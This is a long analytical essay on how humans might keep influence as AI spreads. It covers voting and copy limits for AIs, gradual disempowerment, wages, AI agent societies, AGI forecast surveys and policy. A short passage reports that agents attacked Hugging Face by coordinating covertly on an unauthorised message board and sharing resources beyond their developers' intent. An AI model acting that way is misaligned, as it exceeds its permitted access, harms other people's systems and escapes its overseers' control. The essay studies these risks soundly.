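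Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules people would accept if humans could reproduce as easily as AI can be copied. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit the number. A limit on copying AI therefore needn't be unfair discrimination. Governments could issue a fixed number of permits, or require the creator to set aside enough money for each copy's needs, though the money requirement wouldn't do much to stop a rich AI from making copies.

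A limit on growth might only postpone the problem. If 1,000 AIs grew in number by 10 per cent a year, they would outnumber a million people in about 73 years, assuming the human population stayed the same. At 2 per cent, it would take about 350 years. A permanent cap would protect the human majority, but inspectors would have to watch every large data centre, because copying an AI can be as easy as copying a file. The society would also miss out on the work more AIs could have done and, if AIs can be happy, the happiness they would have had.

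Governments could instead allow copying and make votes unequal. If each copy had a tenth of a vote, humans would hold half the votes in this example, but only a third if the number of copies doubled. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a creator might have to share its own vote with its copies. All ten million would then share one vote, and making more copies would not add to it.

This protects people, but after ten years in different jobs the copies might be as different as identical twins, who each get a vote. An AI could also change each copy slightly and claim that each was a new individual, so officials would need a test for what counted as a copy. Shulman and Bostrom consider the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Equal moral status doesn't always mean equal votes, since children matter as much as adults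 but can't vote. But children can vote once they grow up, while the copies would have almost no say for as long as they existed.

Humans and AIs could each elect their own chamber of a legislature, with a new law needing a majority in both. This would avoid having to weigh one human against one copy of an AI, and the copies could not vote to take people's property without the human chamber's agreement. But each chamber could block changes that the other side badly needed. If AIs owned nearly everything, their chamber could block every tax on it. Within the AI chamber, an AI that had copied itself ten million times would still outvote all the AIs that hadn't.

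Officials would also have to decide which chamber represented a person whose mind ran partly on a computer. A similar rule has caused trouble in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which reserves the seats in its upper house for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminated against a Roma man and a Jewish man, who couldn't stand for election to the house.

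None of these rules would protect people if AI controlled the army and the computers that counted the votes. Salib and Goldstein avoid part of the problem by denying AI a right to copy itself, and they take no firm position on whether it should vote. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants can have secure property without a vote, because a government that took too much from them would lose the benefits of trading with them. Starting without votes for AI is also more cautious, since a government could grant votes later but might never be able to take them back from an AI majority.

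## Would humans keep influence if their work were no longer needed?

Governments have practical reasons to treat their citizens well. They need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that these reasons would weaken if AI did the work instead. Gradual disempowerment means that humans lose influence as AI replaces them step by step in the economy, culture and the state, without any AI revolt.

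In their account, people keep institutions serving their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, suing or choosing what to buy. They also benefit because institutions can't run without them, which is easy to overlook since nobody planned it. A factory owner who cares nothing for her workers still has to pay them enough to turn up. If machines replace the workers, that pressure disappears, even if every machine does exactly what the owner wants.

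### What institutions need from people

Companies need people as workers and customers. Wages give ordinary people influence over what the economy produces, because a bakery makes the bread its customers will pay for. If most income went to the owners of AI, production would follow their spending instead. Companies might also sell mainly to each other, with data centres buying chips and chipmakers buying electricity. Such an economy could grow quickly while making less and less of what most people need.

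States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, which helped defeat the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Automated police would refuse such an order only if somebody had designed them to refuse it.

Culture has depended on people because a song or a religion spread only if they passed it on. An idea had to appeal to people, though it didn't have to be good for them, and cruel ideas have spread widely. If AI systems write much of what people read and choose which of it to show them, what spreads will depend partly on what those systems favour. People would still be the audience, so they might lose less influence over culture than over the economy.

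Being needed does not by itself give people influence. Slave owners in the American South depended on enslaved people's labour and gave them no political voice. Free workers had more influence largely because they could refuse to work, and later because laws protected them when they did. People can also have influence without working. Pensioners, for example, can make it hard for politicians to cut pensions. Dependence on human labour is therefore only one source of influence, and the argument that people would lose their influence without it works only if the other sources are too weak on their own.

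### How one loss could speed up another

Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one institution to cause losses in the others. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with AI. The former employees pay less tax, while the bank earns more and can spend more on lobbying. The government then has more reason to listen to the bank and drops a rule requiring a person to review every refused loan. Other banks can now automate faster. If voters get their news from AI services that depend on the banks' advertising, fewer of them may hear about the change.

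Some invented numbers show how much depends on the strength of these links. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and every point they lose there costs them half a point of influence over politics, which in turn costs them half as much again in the economy. Their total economic loss is

$$10+2.5+0.625+\dots=\frac{10}{1-0.5^2}\approx 13.3$$

so the damage grows by a third and then stops. If each point costs nine-tenths of a point instead, the total is about 53. If it costs a full point or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left.

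Resistance could weaken the links. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, as if society would slide towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may strike, vote for restrictions or turn to violence long before it does. He calls such a sudden social break a "social singularity".

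Jedlička offers historical analogies but doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed, and it could fail even if people fought hard. Still, his objection makes a smooth decline much less plausible. It also suggests that timing matters, because a strike by lorry drivers can bring a country to a halt today but would accomplish little once lorries drove themselves.

### An hour of work for two dollars

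Suppose AI can do an hour of a person's work equally well for $2. Employers will not pay that person much more than $2. At $2 an hour, someone who needs $64 a day to live would have to work 32 hours a day.

There could still be gains from trade. If the person's only alternative is to grow vegetables worth 50 cents an hour, a wage of $1.90 leaves both sides better off, because the employer saves 10 cents and the worker gains $1.40. This is comparative advantage, which is also why the tax lawyer in Salib and Goldstein's example hired a slower accountant. Both sides can gain by trading, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that either will gain enough to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes this point against economists who offer comparative advantage as reassurance.

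A standard model of production shows why the price of labour might fall so low. In a competitive market, a wage equals the value of what one more worker adds:

$$\text{wage}=a\,A\,L^{a-1}K^{b}$$

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of labour, and K is capital such as factories and railways. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. AI that can replace any worker counts as labour, so copying it increases L.

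Suppose labour's share of output, a, is 0.6 and capital's share, b, is 0.4. If AI makes labour ten times as plentiful and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 60 per cent. If capital such as factories and railways also becomes ten times as plentiful, wages return to where they started. But the supply of land can't grow like that. If b is 0.3 and land accounts for the remaining 0.1, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital lowers wages by about 21 per cent, and a thousandfold increase halves them. Technology would have to double output from the same inputs to offset the halving.

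In an economy of humans, wages can't stay below what people need to survive, because the number of workers would fall until wages recovered. AI would remove this floor, since machines need only electricity and upkeep. In an essay, Matthew Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

He argues that technology can't improve forever, because even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is a good reason to expect progress to end eventually, but it can't be used to forecast the next 20 years. His shorter-term forecast depends on AI workers multiplying much faster than the factories and roads they need, and he accepts that faster innovation might outweigh this imbalance for a long time.

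### When computing power is scarce

The $2 price depends on what the owners of the computing power could earn by using it elsewhere. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith supposes that an AI doctor creates $1,000 of value in an hour-long appointment and a human doctor creates $200. If the same computing power could create $2,000 in electrical engineering, it makes sense to use it there and let the human see the patient. Likewise, if owners could earn $20 from an hour of computing power elsewhere, they would no longer sell it for $2, and the worker could ask for nearly $20.

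Smith and Barnett can therefore agree about comparative advantage but disagree about wages, because they expect different things to be scarce. Smith thinks a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for AI, however plentiful it becomes. The history of computing gives some reason to doubt this. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch, told Patel in June 2026 that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, also means that the value of a given amount of computation halves every 18 months. Patel replied that one of Nvidia's older AI chips, the H100, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips were available. So far, demand for AI seems to be keeping computing power scarce.

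Scarce chips protect workers only if AI doesn't also take things that people need. Smith gives the example of horses, which lost their place in cities partly because motor vehicles made better use of urban land. As in Salib and Goldstein's argument, the danger is competition for energy, because the owners of AI might bid up its price until others couldn't afford food. Smith expects most governments to prevent this by limiting data centres or taxing their owners. That seems likely in a democracy, but wages would then depend on political influence, which people might also be losing.

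### When customers want a person

Some customers would pay extra for a human. If patients valued a person's company at $10 an hour more than a machine's, the worker in the example could earn up to $12. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, calls this part of the economy the "relational sector", in which human involvement is part of what the customer is buying. He told Patel that it needn't consist only of ballerinas and baristas. AI could do all of a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis while patients still paid for a person to explain the result and comfort them.

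Imas and his colleagues tested this preference by asking people to bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, people valued it much more if they believed a person had made it. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI-made one didn't change. The result supports the idea that people pay for a connection with the maker, but also suggests that the premium shrinks when the product is no longer unique. A nurse's attention may keep its value better than a print because it can't be copied.

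Even if demand for human contact is large, customers need money to pay for it. Suppose people spend 40 per cent of their income on each other's services and the rest on goods from fully automated companies. Of every $100 they earn, $40 goes to human workers, who spend $16 of it on other workers, and so on. People's income soon falls to almost nothing unless they also own shares in the automated companies or receive some of the profits through taxes.

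### Higher wages, smaller share

People could earn more than they do now and still become economically unimportant. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do any job given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. It distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as arts and crafts, which doesn't. In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, and some supplementary work is still done entirely by people.

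In his model, a person's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to copy their work. Average wages are higher than before AGI, but labour's share of income falls towards zero. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60, roughly their share today. If output rises to 10,000 and workers receive 90, they are 50 per cent better off, but their share has fallen from 60 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

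Fortune (2026) emphasised the comforting implication that much of today's work may never be worth automating. But a job that survives because it matters too little to justify the computing power gives the worker little bargaining power. The average also doesn't show how people whose work is cheap to copy would fare. Someone whose hardest task AI can do for $2 an hour would earn at most $2 an hour. The model also assumes that computing power can grow without limit, whereas Barnett argues that scarce land and energy eventually push wages down.

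### Income without work

Income from investments could replace wages. The person who needs $64 a day needs about $23,400 a year, which would take roughly $470,000 of capital at a return of 5 per cent. Someone with that much in AI shares could live without working, and might benefit from the automation that eliminated their job. Most people have far less, so ownership would protect them only if they acquired shares before AI became very valuable, or if governments gave them shares.

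Public transfers could also make up the missing $6 an hour. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, says governments should act before they lose their reason to care about their citizens. It compares an automated economy to states that live on oil revenue and therefore depend less on their citizens' work. It claims that most citizens of such states, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty, which is wrong for those two countries. Their governments have spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies but allow citizens little political power, so the better lesson is that a state can support people comfortably without giving them much say.

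Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil money, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they come before the wealth. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their government has always depended on them.

### Synthetic sociality

Influence also depends on who decides what things mean. *The Post-Turing Condition* (Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues, 2026) uses "synthetic sociality" for a possible future in which AI systems settle meanings and social order mainly among themselves. In their theory, meaning arises when at least two people refer to the same thing and can disagree about it. For example, two doctors may argue over whether a patient is an "urgent" case, and the patient can join in. In synthetic sociality, AI agents would replace these people.

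For example, a hospital's AI and an ambulance company's AI might exchange thousands of messages a day about which patients are urgent. They could gradually settle on a meaning of "urgent" that keeps both systems running smoothly but that no doctor would accept. Nobody would have ordered the change, and staff might notice only that some patients were waiting longer.

Jelinek and colleagues propose "quadrangulation", which adds a human to the two agents and the thing they are discussing. The agents would have to treat their shared interpretation as incomplete until it took account of people, who could dispute and revise it. Having a person approve the final decision wouldn't be enough if the agents had already fixed the terms. The proposal is sensible, but it includes no design for such a system and no test of whether one works. One test would be to have doctors reject some of the agents' classifications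 and see whether the agents changed how they used the word.

The paper contains no data, and it describes synthetic sociality as something future technology might make possible but today's language models haven't achieved. Observations of AI agents talking to each other therefore can't confirm the whole idea, though they can show whether some parts of it exist.

### What AI agents do together

In *Emergent decentralized regulation in a purely synthetic society*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They used a list of words to measure how strongly each post told others to do something, and found such language in about 18 per cent of posts. More directive posts were more likely to attract corrective replies. Manik and Wang interpret this as a sign that the agents regulate each other without central control.

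The evidence for regulation is weak. The collection has so few comments that at least 85 per cent of its posts received none. The word list measures phrasing, and Manik and Wang say it doesn't reveal intent or whether anyone carried out an instruction. Language models are also trained on many human arguments, so they may correct each other because people do. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) describes Moltbook as a platform that agents joined "of their own accord", but people set up the agents and could tell them to join.

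The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July are a more serious example. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. *The Hermon Moment* (2026), an essay based on METR's study, describes how the agents developed conventions for identifying themselves, claiming shared resources and signalling that an operation should stop. Some risked ending their own runs to obtain information that would help others.

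These agents coordinated in ways their developers hadn't intended, and this affected real computers. But a convention for claiming a file is far from a social order that excludes people, and investigators could read the agents' messages afterwards. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) suggests the term "artificial social fact" for a pattern that arises from repeated interaction among agents and can't be explained by any one of them. It warns against assuming that such patterns make the agents humanlike, and recommends measuring the patterns themselves.

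### Jobs and decisions so far

Employment figures don't yet show that people have become unnecessary. Imas told Patel that the share of Americans of prime working age who had jobs was at its highest since its 2000 peak. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), which combines indicators of AI adoption, investment, robots and electricity use with labour-market projections, concludes that work is shifting between occupations rather than simply disappearing. This conclusion rests on projections, which are weaker evidence than a count of people at work.

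Workers can also start losing bargaining power while employment is still high. Imas described how American telephone operators lost their jobs to automatic exchanges between about 1920 and 1940. Most found other work, but often at lower pay. Much of what happened to them would not have shown up in the national employment rate. He also complained that economists lack good data on which jobs AI is creating and destroying, so the lack of a visible collapse in employment isn't strong evidence that nothing is changing.

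Evidence about decisions is more direct, though it concerns individuals rather than institutions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies conversations in which an AI assistant might distort people's view of reality, or lead them to make judgements that aren't really theirs or act against their own values. It calls this situational disempowerment. Following AI advice doesn't count on its own, and shouldn't, since a person who accepts good advice about a tax form has lost nothing important.

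The paper distinguishes this from the structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people no longer have roles that let them affect the economy or culture. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. For example, an accountant may lose her job to another accountant who has a good AI assistant. The second accountant keeps some influence, at least while the employer still needs her.

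None of this evidence shows gradual disempowerment across a whole society. Present evidence can't refute the theory either, because the theory is mainly about what happens when AI can replace people in nearly every role. For a stronger test, researchers could follow a few public agencies and companies for several years as they automate. They could record how often people overrule the AI, whether complaints from the public still change decisions, and whether workers lose influence before they lose their jobs.

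### Votes, property and law

People who don't work can still have legal rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation through which AI systems could act. It considers the objection that these corporations would accumulate wealth and disempower humanity. It responds that governments could tax them and spend the money mainly on people who lost their jobs, and that humans would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

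This is a serious reply because people's votes count equally whether or not they work. If most voters lost their wages, they would have a strong reason to vote for transfers, and Imas thinks that even a rise of 2 or 3 percentage points in unemployment could become a national emergency if it happened quickly. But voting gives people influence only if officials obey the result and voters can find out what the government is doing. If AI companies supplied most of a state's revenue and ran its offices, the government might find it easier to go against voters than against the companies.

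Property has a similar weakness. Britain's landed aristocrats kept many of their estates after industrialists had overtaken them in wealth, but in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to permanently block most laws. Many people might accept a life like theirs, in which the law protected their comfort better than their influence, at least while they trusted whoever held power. But the aristocrats still lived among humans who needed the same courts and had reasons to respect property. The legal arrangements for humans and AI discussed earlier would have to create such reasons deliberately.

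### Could aligned AI protect human institutions?

AI might also help people keep control. A citizen's AI assistant could read a thousand-page bill, find the clause that would cut her pension, and put her in touch with others who would lose money. Auditors could use AI to check whether a ministry had followed the law. This could especially help people who can't afford a lawyer or a lobbyist.

However, making each AI obey its user wouldn't be enough, because the company that wanted the pension cut would also have obedient AI, and could probably afford much more of it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of world, in which every system obeys its owner and competition still pushes people out. An AI that served the public would help more than one that served whoever paid for it, but somebody would have to decide what serving the public meant and keep checking that the AI was doing it.

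"Gradual Disempowerment" recommends measuring how much influence people have, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening democratic control, and studying how to align whole societies rather than single systems. Some of this could begin now. For example, a government could require that a person with real authority hear appeals against automated decisions, and it could publish how often those appeals succeed. Such rules would be much easier to establish while officials and workers could still press for them by refusing to cooperate.

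## How seriously do researchers, the public and governments take these aims?

Governments have little reason to write such rules early unless they expect AI to match people fairly soon. Surveys and official texts show who expects this, but headlines about them often mix up four attitudes: believing that AGI is possible, expecting it soon, wanting someone to build it, and preparing for a society in which humans are not the leading intelligence. An engineer may be certain that AGI is possible but not expect it within her grandchildren's lifetimes, and a civil servant may prepare for it while dreading it.

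### Do researchers think AGI is possible?

The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, and only four (3.9 per cent) thought AGI could never exist, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. By that definition, 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, and another 43.7 per cent expected it within five years. With so few respondents, these figures are only a rough guide to researchers' views.

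Many researchers doubt that present methods will produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a study that ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025. It received 475 responses, 67 per cent from academics and 19 per cent from corporate researchers (AAAI, 2025). O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

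The 76 per cent figure is about whether a method will work, though people sometimes quote it as if it meant that AGI is far away. A researcher who expected a breakthrough the following year could have given the same answer. "Current" also meant the approaches of 2024 and early 2025. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so those who answered the AGI questions may not represent even the 475. Still, the doubt has persisted through several generations of models. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4 per cent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4 per cent were sure that current methods were enough.

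### Two dates 56 years apart

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers about the arrival of human-level AI. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the latest survey, which was conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10 per cent replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers at frontier developers are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at those venues.

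Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042. AI Impacts defines this as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In answer to a separate question, they gave a 50 per cent chance of "full automation of labor" by 2098, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

It is strange that the date for occupations is later than the date for tasks, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, so nobody had to contradict themselves, but the two groups can't both be right. Perhaps people who read "task" think of something on a computer, while people who read "occupation" picture a nurse or a priest. AI Impacts hasn't found a clear explanation for the gap.

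Wording affects other forecasts too. AI Impacts sometimes asks for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of happening, and sometimes for the probability that it will happen by a given year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists these framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers.

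A single median also doesn't show how uncertain respondents are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combined answers to the two questions from an earlier survey round. Instead of a median, it recommended reporting a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103 that machines could do all tasks or occupations. That range would be more useful than either median to a government planning pensions for people now in school.

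### What a forecast of 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of prominent computer scientists, economists, policy experts and technical staff at frontier developers, along with superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Of the experts and superforecasters who took part, 264 had also answered the panel's first survey in 2025.

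The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A system that met this standard for lawyers, programmers and accountants but not for film editors would not count as AGI.

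The panel then estimated the probability that more than half its members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert answered 80 per cent. If it did happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also answered 80 per cent, and their median year was 2047.

So the experts didn't say that AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2050. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't arrive this century, the probability by 2050 is

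$$0.8\times 0.5=0.4$$

By the same calculation, the probability is 20 per cent by 2039, reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s, and is 60 per cent by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate questions. The forecast is about agreement among panelists, who might take years to agree about a system that already existed.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Milestone | 50 per cent date |
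|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines can do any occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats top professionals in all desk jobs | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

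How demanding each definition is doesn't explain the dates in this table. "Every task" includes physical work, and machines have to be cheaper than people. The institute's definition is less demanding, since it excludes physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much, yet its experts gave a later date than the researchers AI Impacts asked about tasks. One possible reason is that the institute's question, like the one that produced the 2098 date, makes people think through whole occupations.

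Shorter forecasts often concern something narrower. The AI Futures Project, which became known for predicting very rapid progress, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder" in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This is the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company might still need humans for other jobs, such as legal work, so this forecast can be much earlier than 2050 without contradicting the panel's.

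Percentages can also mislead when they don't measure probability. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of its panel, a reader pointed out that one question asked what share of panelists would choose each of three scenarios in 2030. Someone could be sure that the slow-progress scenario would get the most votes but still expect 30 per cent of panelists to choose a faster one, so the 30 per cent would not be the chance of faster progress. The institute agreed to correct how it had reported the results.

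### Have the forecasters kept up?

The panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) acknowledged. A single missed forecast is weak evidence, though, because unlikely events do sometimes happen.

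But later forecasting errors were also underestimates. On a test of very hard programming problems, the panel's median forecast was that the best AI would score 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from newer results that this forecast substantially underestimated progress.

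The spring survey had a similar problem before it had ended. The panel forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. Length was measured by how long a task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, only about 18 minutes short of the median forecast for the end of the year.

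The forecast date for all tasks in AI Impacts' surveys has also moved earlier each time, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If researchers had fully used what they knew each time, some revisions should have moved the date later. Different people answered each round, which may explain some of the change, but the pattern is a reason to suspect that 2042 is also too late.

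Forecasters who underestimated AI's benchmark scores could still be right about when it will replace workers, because high scores don't show that a system can do a worker's job. AGI may therefore arrive later than company leaders expect.

### What do researchers want?

In the AAAI survey, 77 per cent of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. However, about 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control the results. Most respondents (82 per cent) also wanted public ownership of any AGI that a private company developed, which very few companies would accept.

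When AI Impacts asked researchers in December 2024 which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, almost 40 per cent wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it, perhaps by combining the answers for slowing and stopping from the same poll. Opinion may have shifted after the attack on Hugging Face, but the questions and samples differ too much to prove it.

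Researchers also disagree about whether it is sensible to ask them for the odds of catastrophe. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and about a quarter of researchers gave at least 25 per cent. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, although people could survive disempowerment and even be content under the rule of machines.

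Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, declined to take part in an earlier round of the survey because he thought many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If many researchers with his views also declined, the results would overstate how concerned researchers are.

To avoid suggesting any danger, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Their survey, conducted in June and July 2024, received 4,260 usable responses. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6 per cent, while 4 per cent named alignment and control and only 3 per cent named existential risk. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than as potential superintelligence.

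That conclusion goes beyond what the question asked. A researcher can think AI has a 10 per cent chance of disempowering humanity in 2060 and still worry most about forged videos at the next election. AI Impacts' own respondents had similar priorities. Of them, 83 per cent thought the easy spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The two surveys are therefore compatible, and many researchers take the extreme danger seriously but few rank it as their main concern.

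### What does the public think?

In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control. Among those who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful.

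These answers are only a loose measure of what people expect, because "somewhat likely" might mean 20 per cent to one person and 70 to another. They also don't show what people want done. In an older poll of American voters, 63 per cent agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16 per cent disagreed and 21 per cent didn't know (PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*).

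Support looks even higher when the question is broader. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for tighter rules, in which 83 per cent of Americans favoured "regulating or slowing" AI. People who only want labels on AI-generated pictures could agree with that, as could people who want to close every AI laboratory. The institute's other finding is more informative because it involves a trade-off: 65 per cent wanted American companies to moderate their pace even if China didn't agree to do so.

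Pollsters can't assume that the public uses AI terms the way researchers do. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes an older survey in which the median American guess was two years until AGI, but five years until "human-level" AI and five until superintelligence. By most definitions, AGI is at least roughly human-level, so many respondents were probably guessing what the letters stood for. Questions about AI that people "can no longer control" are easier to understand, though they don't specify which people control it now.

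Survey results also depend on who is asked. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 56 per cent of AI experts but only 17 per cent of American adults expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked almost the same question in spring 2026, 57.5 per cent of experts and 42 per cent of the public expected a positive effect. The public probably did not become so much more hopeful while experts' views stayed the same. People willing to fill in long forecasting surveys may be unusually interested in technology, or the two surveys may have offered different middle options.

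Researchers and the public disagree more about AI's benefits than about its dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with an official survey in Britain and found that both groups had the same top three concerns: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36 per cent of the British public didn't think AI could improve people's lives, compared with less than 1 per cent of researchers.

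### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

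The campaign's signatures show that people in very different political groups oppose superintelligence, but not what share of the public does, because people who disagreed had nothing to sign. The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, which is better evidence of public opinion even though the sponsor had a view. Sixty-four per cent wanted developers either to wait until superhuman AI was proven safe and controllable or never to build it, and about 5 per cent wanted them to go as fast as possible.

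Someone can sign the statement without opposing AGI or thinking superintelligence should never exist. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support. A government that wanted to turn it into law would have to decide both, and the AI Impacts results suggest that scientists are far from agreeing on anything similar.

### Have governments adopted AGI as a goal?

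In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot bind it, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations acted as the "chief enabler" of American companies in a race to AGI, through investment, executive power and a failure to regulate. Such help can speed up AGI, but it is weak evidence that officials share the companies' goal, since they may care only about exports or drones.

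The White House used a stronger term in September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to news reports, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its measures aren't specific to AI, and a bank could adopt them unchanged. They treat advanced AI as a risk that good management can handle, and don't address what would happen to human authority if superintelligence arrived.

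Days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the two governments can discuss accidents without agreeing on the name. The talks don't commit either country to building superintelligence or to stopping. The incident channel is more useful than the talks, since officials could use it the next time a company's agents attack someone else's computers.

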